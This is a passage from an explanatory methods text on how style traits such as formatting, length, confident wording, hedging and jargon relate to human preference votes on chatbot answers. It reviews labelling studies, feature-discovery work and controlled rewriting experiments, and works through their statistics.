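Suppose a trait has a strength of 0.10 in a set of 1,000 pairs. If the trait applies to every pair, κ is also 0.10 and agreement is 55%, so the label matches the vote in 550 pairs and contradicts it in 450. If the trait applies to only half the pairs, κ must be 0.20 and agreement 60%, so there are 300 matches and 200 contradictions. Both cases have 100 more matches than contradictions. When every vote has a winner, strength is this margin divided by the total number of pairs. A trait that applies to 5% of pairs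 therefore can't have a strength above 0.05, even if its label matches the vote in every one of those pairs.

Findeis and colleagues applied the tool to 10,000 English conversations that Chatbot Arena collected between June and August 2024, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the labelling model. Two of the researchers also labelled ten traits by hand in 101 pairs. The last column of the table shows how often Gemini and the two researchers picked the same answer, counting only pairs where both marked the trait as applicable.

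| The answer … | Strength | 95% interval | Gemini agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.16 to 0.19 | 89% |
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.14 to 0.18 | 95% |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 64% |
| provides more examples | 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.11 | not checked |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.11 | 84% |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.04 | not checked |
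| is more concise | −0.09 | −0.11 to −0.08 | 95% |

Confident answers tended to win and answers that admitted uncertainty tended to lose, but both associations were modest. Answers with an avoidant tone (−0.07) and outright refusals (−0.05) also tended to lose, so some of the apparent penalty for uncertainty may be a penalty for not answering the question.

Strength is also not adjusted for answer length or for which models wrote the answers, so the figures for examples and confidence may partly reflect longer answers and better models.

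The list has no trait for specialised terms; the closest are formal language, mathematical notation, references to sources and conclusions without full reasoning. None of these was among the five highest or five lowest on Chatbot Arena, so their strengths there all lie between −0.03 and 0.10. In MultiPref, a dataset with both expert and non-expert judges, formal language had a strength of 0.10 to 0.13. Formal language is a poor substitute for technical wording, because a solicitor's letter can be formal without using technical terms, and a programmer's informal chat message can be full of them.

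### Checking the labels against people

The labels are reliable for visible traits such as length and layout, but much less reliable for factual correctness. The two researchers agreed on 90% of the pairs where both thought correctness applied, whereas Gemini matched their pooled judgement only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The strength of 0.11 is therefore weak evidence that voters notice correct answers.

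Confidence has a different problem, because people disagree about it. The two researchers picked the same answer as more confident in 67% of the pairs where both thought the trait applied, compared with 89% for verbosity. They agreed on whether it applied only slightly more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.10). When they picked opposite answers, the pooled judgement counted the trait as not applicable, so Gemini's 84% for confidence leaves out the pairs that people found hardest.

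If labelling errors are random and each label is right with probability q, the measured κ is the true κ multiplied by 2q − 1. At 84% accuracy the factor is 0.68, so a true κ of 0.15 would appear as 0.10. At 64% accuracy the factor is 0.28, and the same κ would appear as 0.04.

Errors that follow a pattern are more serious, because they can create an association. If the labelling model marks answers as correct because they are well organised and assertive, its correctness label partly measures organisation and assertiveness. Findeis and colleagues found that the labels for correctness tended to agree with those for structure, verbosity, examples and confidence. They thought these connections were often real but that the labelling model might exaggerate them.

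A second labelling model can expose such problems. In a separate comparison of chatbots, the researchers measured how much more casual GPT-5.1 Chat's language was than GPT-4o's. The strength was 0.03 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the labelling model and 0.63 with Claude Haiku 4.5. If they had used only one of these labelling models, they would have reported either no difference or a very large one.

An analyst who adds a trait such as "uses more specialised terms" should have at least two people label a random sample of answer pairs without seeing the votes or the model's labels. They should first decide whether the trait applies and then which answer shows it more, since either judgement can be unreliable even when the other is not. Their agreement shows how well defined the trait is. A sample of 100 pairs gives only a rough check. If the trait applies to 60 of them, an agreement rate of 84%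 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

### Discovering traits without a list

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) start from the answers instead of a list of traits. They first convert each answer into an embedding, a set of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but no single number in the result has a clear meaning.

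A sparse autoencoder makes this record easier to interpret. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a limited set of features. Here it is trained without the votes and has 32 features, of which only about four are nonzero for a typical pair. With so few available, each feature has to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs. A feature's value is positive when answer A shows more of it and negative when answer B does.

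To name each feature, the researchers gave GPT-5 five answer pairs with very high values for that feature and asked what distinguished the two answers. They repeated this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. GPT-5 mini then used each description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description whose labels correlated best with the feature's values. If even the best description showed no reliable correlation, they dropped the feature.

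Only then do the votes come in. For each feature j, a logistic regression estimates its association with winning while holding length constant:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β_j z_j + γℓ))

Here z_j is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The reported effect is the change in A's predicted win rate when A, rather than B, has more of the feature. A change of +19 percentage points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and the other answer wins about 40.5%.

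Unlike style control, this regression has no columns for the models, so the effects of the discovered traits may include differences between models, as in the French analysis without those columns.

### Results that change with the dataset

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, five of which appear in the table. In Community Alignment, people compared answers that a single model had written to reflect diverse values. In HH-RLHF, people compared early chatbots for helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM focuses on controversial subjects. The Reddit data uses upvotes on comments, so people wrote the text as well as judging it. The table's last column gives the share of pairs in which the feature was active.

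| Dataset | The answer … | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | gives structured detail with examples and tools | +3 | 14% |
| Arena | is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | gives concrete, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
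| HH-RLHF | includes specific, actionable details | +6 | 5% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | omits measurements, exact data and links | +7 | 10% |

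Voters most consistently favor formatting and direct, relevant answers. Many of the smaller figures could be due to chance. On Arena, only seven of the 22 features with a reliable description were statistically significantly associated with the votes, compared with 29 of 31 on Community Alignment.

PRISM's participants disliked both answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering and answers that asserted definitive opinions. Movva and colleagues conclude that people wanted the model to engage with controversial questions in a balanced way. On Arena, refusing the request had the largest effect of any feature (−31 points). In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied. Some of the dislike of cautious answers may come from similar requests, so these results do not show that voters penalize ordinary scientific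 hedges such as "probably".

Multiplying the change in win rate by the share of pairs gives a rough way to compare the two methods. For refusals on Arena, 0.31 × 0.16 gives 0.05, the same size as the strength in *Feedback Forensics*. For formatting, 0.19 × 0.45 gives 0.09, about half the *Feedback Forensics* strength of 0.17. The control for length may explain part of that gap, but the studies also used different sets of votes and defined formatting differently.

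Each autoencoder learns its own features, so similar descriptions from two datasets may refer to different things. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini label the same fixed set of traits in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Some preferences reversed between datasets. An informal, expressive tone was associated with winning on Arena, but on PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any trait tested. Flippant jokes helped on Arena and Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF. Findeis and colleagues, using their own labels, also found that PRISM's participants favoured politer and less casual language than Arena's voters.

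These reversals mean that a finding about style on one site may not hold on another. Arena voters' preference for informality is also evidence against the idea that they generally favour an expert tone. It provides little evidence about technical terms, though, because the informal trait covered jokes, exclamations and emoji, which can all appear alongside specialised vocabulary.

People within one dataset also differ in their preferences. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists had the most negative average effect of any feature, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of participants preferred prose. An average effect near zero for technical terms could likewise result from one group liking them and another not.

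### Asking why an answer won

A simpler method is to tell a language model which answer won and ask why. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) did this in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asking GPT-4o for the most likely stylistic reasons behind 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. They grouped the resulting 4,469 different reasons into 21 common categories. The model gave clarity as a reason for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%.

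These percentages describe how GPT-4o explained the winners. They are not effect sizes, since the losing answers may have been just as clear. To test the explanations, the researchers showed pairs of answers to 50 people, told them which answer most people preferred, and asked them to select the likely reasons from a list. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time. But like GPT-4o, they knew which answer had won, so their agreement shows only that the explanation sounded plausible.

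Prolific, which recruits research participants, ran a stricter test. It showed a model people's choices, had the model explain them, and turned the explanations into traits such as citing named sources or committing to a recommendation. It then had the traits scored again without revealing the choices. Predictions of people's choices became 1.4 points worse with these blind scores, and Prolific concluded that the explanations had been rationalisations. Any trait that a model proposes after seeing which answer won needs a test of this kind, on votes that weren't used to propose it.

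Voters can also explain their own choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair, and each gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. An analyst could search these reasons for complaints about jargon or praise for exact steps. But people do not always know why they chose an answer, and their instructions may have influenced them. For programming questions, they were told to consider whether the code had enough comments, so a preference for commented code may not be spontaneous. The annotators gave one overall preference and did not score complex or verbose language separately, so the preferences alone cannot show whether complex wording helped.

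Some Community Alignment participants explained their choices, so Movva and colleagues could compare their features with voters' own words. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that the features capture some of what people say they care about, but the high rate for random features shows how easily a general description can fit an explanation.

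### No discovered trait for technical wording

As of December 2026, no vote study appears to have identified precise terminology or methodological detail as a discovered trait, so neither has an effect size to report. The closest results are mixed. On Reddit, comments without measurements, exact data or links did better by 7 points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and unsafe answers, avoiding specific tools, platforms and technical implementations was associated with a 2-point lower win rate. Arena's feature for structured detail with examples and tools had an effect of +3 points, but it combines several traits and doesn't measure vocabulary.

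Grouping reasons into categories can also hide a trait. Vodrahalli and colleagues' category for conciseness includes "Simplicity of Language", a preference for plain wording that could apply equally to long and short answers. Their accuracy category includes "Precision". For computing questions, their "Direction" category includes step-by-step explanations and instructions for running code, both of which are methodological detail. That category accounts for only 1.16% of all votes, and it also contains general guidance on making decisions. Anyone interested in technical wording should search the original reasons, which the researchers have released, as well as the 21 categories.

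Movva and colleagues had less chance of finding such a trait because they removed questions with objectively correct answers, including mathematics and programming, where specialised terms and explicit procedures are most common. Also, no method can detect a preference for a trait that doesn't vary between the two answers. If both models call the button "tare", the vote doesn't show whether the cook liked the word.

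There may not be much left to find on the remaining Arena questions. Movva and colleagues compared predictions from their features with those of a reward model, which was trained on the preference data to score answers. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen win gets a higher score than a randomly chosen loss, which is 0.5 for guessing. The features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so another trait would have little room to improve the predictions unless this fairly small reward model also failed to detect it. In HH-RLHF the gap was much wider, with 0.587 for the features and 0.789 for the reward model.

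The most direct way to fill the gap is to add the missing traits to a labelling tool. "Uses more specialised terms", "uses specialised terms where plain words would do" and "gives more explicit steps or parameters" should be separate labels, since an answer can have any one of them without the others. Whether a term is unnecessary depends on the reader, so the labelling model needs the prompt as well as the answers. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety of vocabulary, and adding these labels to their regression would show how much of its association with votes is explained by technical terms.

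### When one trait stands for another

Even an accurate label can be misleading about why answers won. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, someone who had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice on renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Voters were probably reacting to that irrelevance. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

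The method is prone to this because it compares embeddings of the answers without the prompts. It can detect that an answer mentions sustainability, but it can't directly measure whether the user wanted to hear about it. Similarly, answers full of specialised terms might win because they named the right problem or lose because they addressed the wrong one, and the discovered trait would be "uses technical terms" either way.

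Reading pairs with high and low values is the simplest check, and Movva and colleagues recommend it. An analyst can then add a likely rival explanation, such as relevance, to the regression in the same way as correctness, and see whether the coefficient for technical terms shrinks. This works only if relevance is labeled accurately.

Researchers can also test the discovery method on texts with known traits. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, created 200 job application letters with planted traits, such as years of experience and involvement in open-source software. They kept the traits nearly uncorrelated and limited their correlation with length. They checked separately whether a discovered trait's scores tracked those of a planted trait, whether its name matched that trait, and how much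 its scores also reflected other planted traits. Their method, which has a model compare letters in pairs and combines the comparisons statistically, recovered every planted trait. A model asked to find the traits in the whole collection at once missed some and blended others.

An analyst could plant jargon in a sample of answers in the same way and check whether the method finds it and names it correctly. The votes should still come from people, because a trait that LLM judges (language models that compare answers in place of people) favor may have no effect on human votes. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used the same length-controlled measure to compare human choices with those of LLM judges. The two agreed only about 70% of the time on a combined set of preferences, and several traits had clearly different effects on their choices.

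## Testing a style effect with the content held fixed

A regression on recorded votes can adjust only for differences that someone has measured. An experiment avoids this problem by starting from a single answer. The experimenter makes one version with more technical terms and one with fewer, and asks people which they prefer. If both versions say the same thing, a consistent preference must come from the wording.

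Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set out the difference for reward models, and the same reasoning applies to human voters. Let W be 1 for an answer that has the feature and 0 for one that doesn't, and let S be the score. Recorded data give the difference between two averages over different answers:

E[S | W = 1] − E[S | W = 0]

An experiment estimates the average difference between two versions of the same answer:

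E[S(with the feature) − S(without it)]

The two can differ greatly. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, a comparison of their average scores includes the effect of the typos. With votes in place of scores, the experimental effect is the share of pairs in which voters prefer the version with the feature, minus 50%.

### Rewriting the answer twice

A language model can do the rewriting, but it rarely changes only what the instruction mentions. Suppose the cook with the faulty kitchen scale got a carelessly typed answer:

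| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | scale is 3 grams to high so just add flour til it shows 203 |
| Rewritten with jargon | The instrument exhibits a constant positive zero offset of 3 grams. Dispense flour until the indicated mass attains 203. |
| Rewritten again in plain words | The scale reads 3 grams too high. Add flour until it shows 203. |

The plain rewrite is as tidy as the jargon version, so a vote between them comes much closer to measuring the effect of jargon alone. A vote between the jargon version and the original could also reflect the jargon version's better spelling.

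Reber and colleagues tested this method on an effect that should be zero, that of a film review's first letter on its reward model score. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse, and rewrite the result to switch it back. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant, and its second, which began with a vowel again, both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore have attributed a loss of 2 points to the vowel, when the difference came from GPT-4o correcting the spelling. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as typos increased.

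The correction works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change when adding the feature as when removing it, and if those changes affect the score by the same amount with or without the feature. Jargon may well violate the first condition. For example, a plain answer may say only that a scale reads too high, which could mean a zero offset or a span error. A rewriter that adds technical terms has to pick one, and so adds a claim, while a rewriter that removes them may drop a distinction that mattered.

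Adding jargon to plain answers can have a different effect from removing it from answers that already had it, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two separately. Someone judging a leaderboard mainly needs the effect of removal, because people voted on answers containing terms that the models used without being told to, and some of those terms will have been useful.

### Checks before anyone votes

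Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should list the claims in each version and mark any that appear in only one. The experimenter should then edit or remove mismatched pairs. The experimenter should also compare the versions' word counts, having decided beforehand how large a difference to accept, for instance 10%. Checking by hand is worth the effort because a model may not follow its instructions. When Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, asked GPT-4 for answers with planted errors, some came back without any, so they read every answer and edited where necessary.

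The experimenter also needs to check that the rewriting changed only the intended feature. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had a separate group of people rate each answer's complexity and assertiveness. These raters tended to find answers in simple language less assertive. Without this check, an experimenter testing jargon might mistake an effect of confidence for an effect of jargon.

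Each voter should see the answers in random order. In Wu and Aji's data, the crowd workers leaned towards the first answer and the experts towards the second, so a fixed order could create or hide a preference. Voters should also be able to call a tie, because someone who cares only about content has no reason to prefer either of two answers with the same content, and forcing a choice adds noise. Finally, a few pairs with an obvious loser will show whether people are reading the answers. Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt for this purpose, and their raters scored these lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time.

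### People's choices between rewritten pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides the most direct human test of jargon. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used the double-rewriting method on five features. For jargon, length and structure (lists and similar formatting), they took 100 single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), they generated 100 questions that express an opinion. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-processing research, 78 of them written by people. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it.

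Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. For every feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific. All were fluent in English and had passed Prolific's assessment for AI tasks. Each could judge at most three pairs, so that no one person's taste could dominate the result. Participants chose an answer or called a tie, and gave a short reason. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because many of the questions required specialist knowledge.

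The researchers then took the majority verdict for each pair and dropped pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split. The last column of the table gives the 95% interval implied by the number of remaining pairs.

| Feature added | Pairs with a winner | Version with the feature won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 95 | 89.5% | 82% to 94% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | about 50% | 40% to 60% |
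| Length | 89 | 33.7% | 25% to 44% |
| Jargon | 91 | 20.9% | 14% to 30% |

The jargon version won 19 of 91 pairs. Counting the nine dropped pairs as half a win each would raise its share to just 23.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that people chose the vague version much less often than reward models did.

A majority of three exaggerates a preference, so 20.9% is not directly comparable with a share of arena votes, each of which comes from one person. Average agreement with the majority on the jargon pairs was 77.3%, with a unanimous verdict counted as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%. If agreement was the same whichever version won, and every dissenter voted for the other version, jargon received 0.209 × 0.773 + 0.791 × 0.227, or about 34%, of the individual votes. That is still a clear preference for plain wording, equivalent to about 115 rating points.

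The result for length is more surprising, because longer answers tend to win in recorded votes. Here the instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which amounts to asking for padding. People disliked the padding, which fits the view that longer answers win on arenas partly because they contain more content. But the rewriting still changed the content. In the paper's illustration, the longer answer about the benefits of exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. The test therefore shows little about elaboration that a user would want, such as a good example.

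Structure is the only feature whose effect clearly has the same direction in the experiment and the recorded votes. However, the paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a printing error. If GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the two versions may have differed in tone as well as layout.

### The 54.4% figure and where it comes from

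Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, a set of preference data for training reward models. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer contained jargon. When only one answer in a pair did, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the answer with more jargon won 20.9% of the time, so people seem to choose against jargon in an experiment even though they favour it in ordinary data.

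However, most of the preferences in the ordinary data did not come from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as the choices of human annotators, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the origin of all 81,973 pairs in the collection:

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | Scores from ArmoRM, a reward model |
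| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | A rule about refusing or complying |

Liu and colleagues mark both HelpSteer2 and WildGuardMix as human-labelled. But in WildGuardMix the preferred answer is always the refusal if the request is harmful and the compliant answer if it is harmless, so nobody chose between the wordings. HelpSteer2 is the only one of the two where people scored each answer and the one with the higher helpfulness score became the preferred answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues used version 0.2 of the collection. *RM-R1* (2025) gives the same numbers of HelpSteer2 and WildGuardMix pairs for that version.

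If the 2,500 pairs were a fair sample, only about 220 were based on people's ratings of the answers. Suppose people chose jargon in just 20.9% of those pairs, and answers with jargon were equally common in all four sources. The overall rate would still be 54.4% if the rate in the other sources were 57.6%. The 54.4% figure is therefore mainly evidence about the preferences of ArmoRM and GPT-4, and it does not conflict with the human experiment. An analyst could check this by calculating the rate for HelpSteer2 alone.

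The difference between 54.4% and an even split may also be due to chance. The figure comes only from the pairs in which exactly one answer had jargon, and if there were fewer than about 500 of them, its 95% interval would include 50%.

### Why people may have rejected the jargon

The source of the labels explains why the two figures can differ, but not why people chose the jargon answers so rarely. The jargon may have been exaggerated. GPT-4o's instructions called for "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon" suited to a technically proficient audience. In the paper's example, the plain sentence says that exercise helps maintain a healthy body weight, and the jargon version says that it "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". Few models would write this in reply to a one-sentence question about exercise unless instructed to. People who reject such an answer may still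 like an occasional technical term.

The jargon version in the illustration also adds content, because "adipocyte lipolysis" (the breakdown of fat in fat cells) names a mechanism that the plain version leaves out. The researchers wanted the versions to have roughly equal lengths and otherwise the same content, but they did not tell GPT-4o to preserve either in their instructions for jargon.

The participants may also have been the wrong readers, and specialists might have voted differently. Prolific's assessment tests whether people can do AI tasks and doesn't select them for knowledge of the subject. GPT-4o was told to write the plain version in language that "a non-expert audience can easily understand", so it wrote that version for people like the participants and the other for specialists. The participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, whereas an arena visitor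 usually knows why they asked and may have used technical terms in the question.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon was more noticeable in the rewritten pairs because little else differed. In ordinary pairs, a difference in correctness or completeness can easily outweigh it. This may be part of the explanation, but it would only reveal a dislike of jargon that people already had. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlation with people's choices was about the same in the rewritten pairs as in the Skywork sample.

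Finally, jargon may accompany better content in ordinary answers. Mathematics and programming make up 64% of the Magpie pairs, so at least 46% of the whole collection, and correct solutions in those subjects often need technical terms. Hosking and colleagues found more direct evidence. When they told models to write like experts, using complex language and technical terms, the researchers themselves counted fewer factual errors in the answers. Rewriting a finished answer cannot reduce errors in this way, since the facts are meant to stay the same.

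Different experiments could separate these explanations. If exaggeration was the problem, testing versions with one, three and ten added terms should show how many it takes for people's preference to turn. If the readers were the problem, people who work in the field should judge the same pairs differently. To test whether jargon merely accompanies good content, an experimenter could take recorded votes in which only one answer had jargon and rewrite that answer twice, once with the jargon and once in plain language. New voters would compare each rewrite with the original rival. If the plain version did just as well as the one with jargon, the jargon was not the reason people had voted for the answer.

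The rewritten pairs are the best evidence so far on how jargon itself affects people's choices. They do not support the idea that technical wording impresses ordinary readers when the content stays roughly the same. They do not rule out a benefit from moderate technical wording or from terms the reader already knows.

### Earlier experiments with planted errors

Before anyone tested jargon this way, Wu and Aji ran a test that changed the facts instead. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that needed no special expertise. Some answers were correct, and others had factual errors, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. The major ones included false facts and bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with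 stress.

Wu and Aji compared every kind of answer with every other kind on each question, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 crowd workers in the United States, who had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged 200 of the comparisons. Wu and Aji call these 20 people experts, though their expertise was in English rather than in the subjects of the questions. The Elo ratings in the table are on the same scale as rating points.

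| Answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

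In the crowd workers' ratings, several major errors lowered a 100-word answer's score by 66 points, while halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121. By these ratings, a longer answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time. By the experts' ratings, however, the short correct answer would win 69% of the time. Small differences in the table mean little. The crowd rated the short answer with one minor error above the short correct answer, probably by chance, and the experts' ratings are based on only about 33 comparisons for each kind of answer.

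Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Even on accuracy alone, the crowd gave short answers with several major errors almost the same rating as short correct ones, at 955 and 963.

The study is good evidence that crowd workers miss errors or don't mind them much, but weaker evidence that they chose answers for their style. A 100-word answer about stress can contain twice as much advice as a 50-word one, so workers who preferred longer answers may have preferred the extra content. The study did not vary technical wording or confidence across its twelve kinds of answer.

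### Assertive and complex answers

Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. For complex answers, they told the models to use long words and technical terms, "as if you are an expert". The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The study collected 7,200 annotations, including quality checks, on 1,500 answers.

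Quality correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68) and perceived complexity (0.53). Answers written under the assertive and complex instructions scored slightly higher than usual, and cautious ones scored lowest. This seems to contradict the result for jargon, but here each model wrote a new answer under each instruction, so the content could change along with the tone. Complex answers contained fewer factual errors, as noted above. The cautious instruction also told models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. People who marked the cautious answers down may have been objecting to the lack of an answer.

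The researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowd's, leaving out refusals. The crowd missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. It also reported more factual errors than usual in cautious answers, although the researchers found fewer, probably because these answers were shorter and made fewer claims. This comparison accounts for the real number of errors, so it is stronger evidence than the correlations are that an assertive tone makes people more trusting. However, the researchers knew the aims of the study and acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. They found no similar effect for technical language, as the crowd's estimates of factual errors did not vary significantly with complexity.

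In a separate experiment in the same paper, raters marked answers to the wrong prompt as less factual as well as less relevant, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. This shows that overall impressions can affect judgements of accuracy, so when voters score accuracy and style separately, the two scores will probably still influence each other.

### Longer explanations, hedges and added detail

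In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept correctness fixed by having a model choose its answer before it wrote an explanation, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate. The questions came from a multiple-choice exam collection and a trivia set. In the main experiment, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths, each worded with low, medium or high confidence, and estimated the probability that the model was right.

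Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants were also more confident when the wording sounded more certain. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's estimated probability of being right, participants' judgements became more accurate. A hedge that appears when the model is likely to be wrong is therefore useful, and a preference for answers without hedges can leave users worse off.

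The effect of a hedge can depend on its wording. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. First-person hedges lowered users' confidence in a model's answer and their willingness to act on it, but made the users' own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges did not significantly affect users' confidence or willingness to act. The hedges did not depend on whether the answer was correct, so users probably benefited by relying less on the model in general. Experiments on confident wording should therefore test first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", separately from impersonal ones, such as "it is possible that".

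An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) came closer to testing methodological detail. Participants read the history of a puzzle in which one partner gave instructions and the other placed the pieces. They then saw the second partner's latest message and judged whether the move was correct. The main conditions averaged 42 participants each.

| Message | Perceived correctness (0 to 100) | Wrong moves accepted |
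|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| More detailed | 67.3 | 57.1% |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 36.4% |

Added detail made people less inclined to believe that a move was correct, presumably because they could check the detail against the instruction. More doubt was justified, since only 36% of the pieces in the puzzles had gone in the right place. If detail merely impressed people, it should have had the opposite effect. But the messages described a single move that participants could compare with a request. A reader who sees a list of parameters in an answer about soil chemistry may have no such way to check it.

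*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that features of a model's explanations predicted how much users' confidence grew, after adjusting for demographics. The relationship depended on how actively users engaged. Engaged users may get better explanations from a model, so this correlation doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain in confidence.

People did not choose between two answers in any of these experiments. An answer that seems more likely to be correct should have an advantage in a vote, but a voter who sees two answers also has a chance to notice that they disagree. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which people vote on pairs of answers rewritten to differ only in confident wording or only in methodological detail.

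### How many pairs a test needs

A test with 100 pairs can find a large effect like the one for jargon, but it will usually miss the smaller effects found in recorded votes. Its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way (1.96 × 0.5/√100). To have an 80% chance of telling a true win rate p from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an experimenter needs n independent pairs:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

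For a win rate of 55%, the top line is 0.98 + 0.418, or 1.398. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 780 pairs. The number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller:

| True win rate | Rating points | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 54% | 28 | 1,220 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |

The 54% row matches the French estimate for varied vocabulary, and detecting an effect that small would take a test twelve times the size of the one for jargon. An experimenter who plans to drop tied pairs would need to start with more. If 9% of pairs are tied, as happened with jargon, about 860 pairs are needed to end up with 780.

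Collecting several votes on each pair helps less than collecting the same number of votes on new pairs, because voters who see the same two texts tend to agree. The formula for repeated voters also applies here, with m as the number of votes per pair. If three votes on a pair have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.6. The experimenter then needs about 1,250 votes on 420 pairs to match 780 single votes on different pairs. This can still save money if careful rewriting costs more than voting. The analysis should use the individual votes and allow for the correlation, because taking majorities changes what is measured. If 55% of individual votes favour jargon and the votes are independent, a majority of three will favour it in 57% of pairs.

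Showing that a style has no important effect takes a lot of data. If 780 pairs split evenly, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 46.5% to 53.5%, and a 53.5% win rate corresponds to a 24-point rating advantage. Ruling out a 14-point advantage, the gap between fifth and fifteenth place in the earlier Arena example, would take about 2,400 evenly split pairs.

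## Checking whether the voters could judge the content

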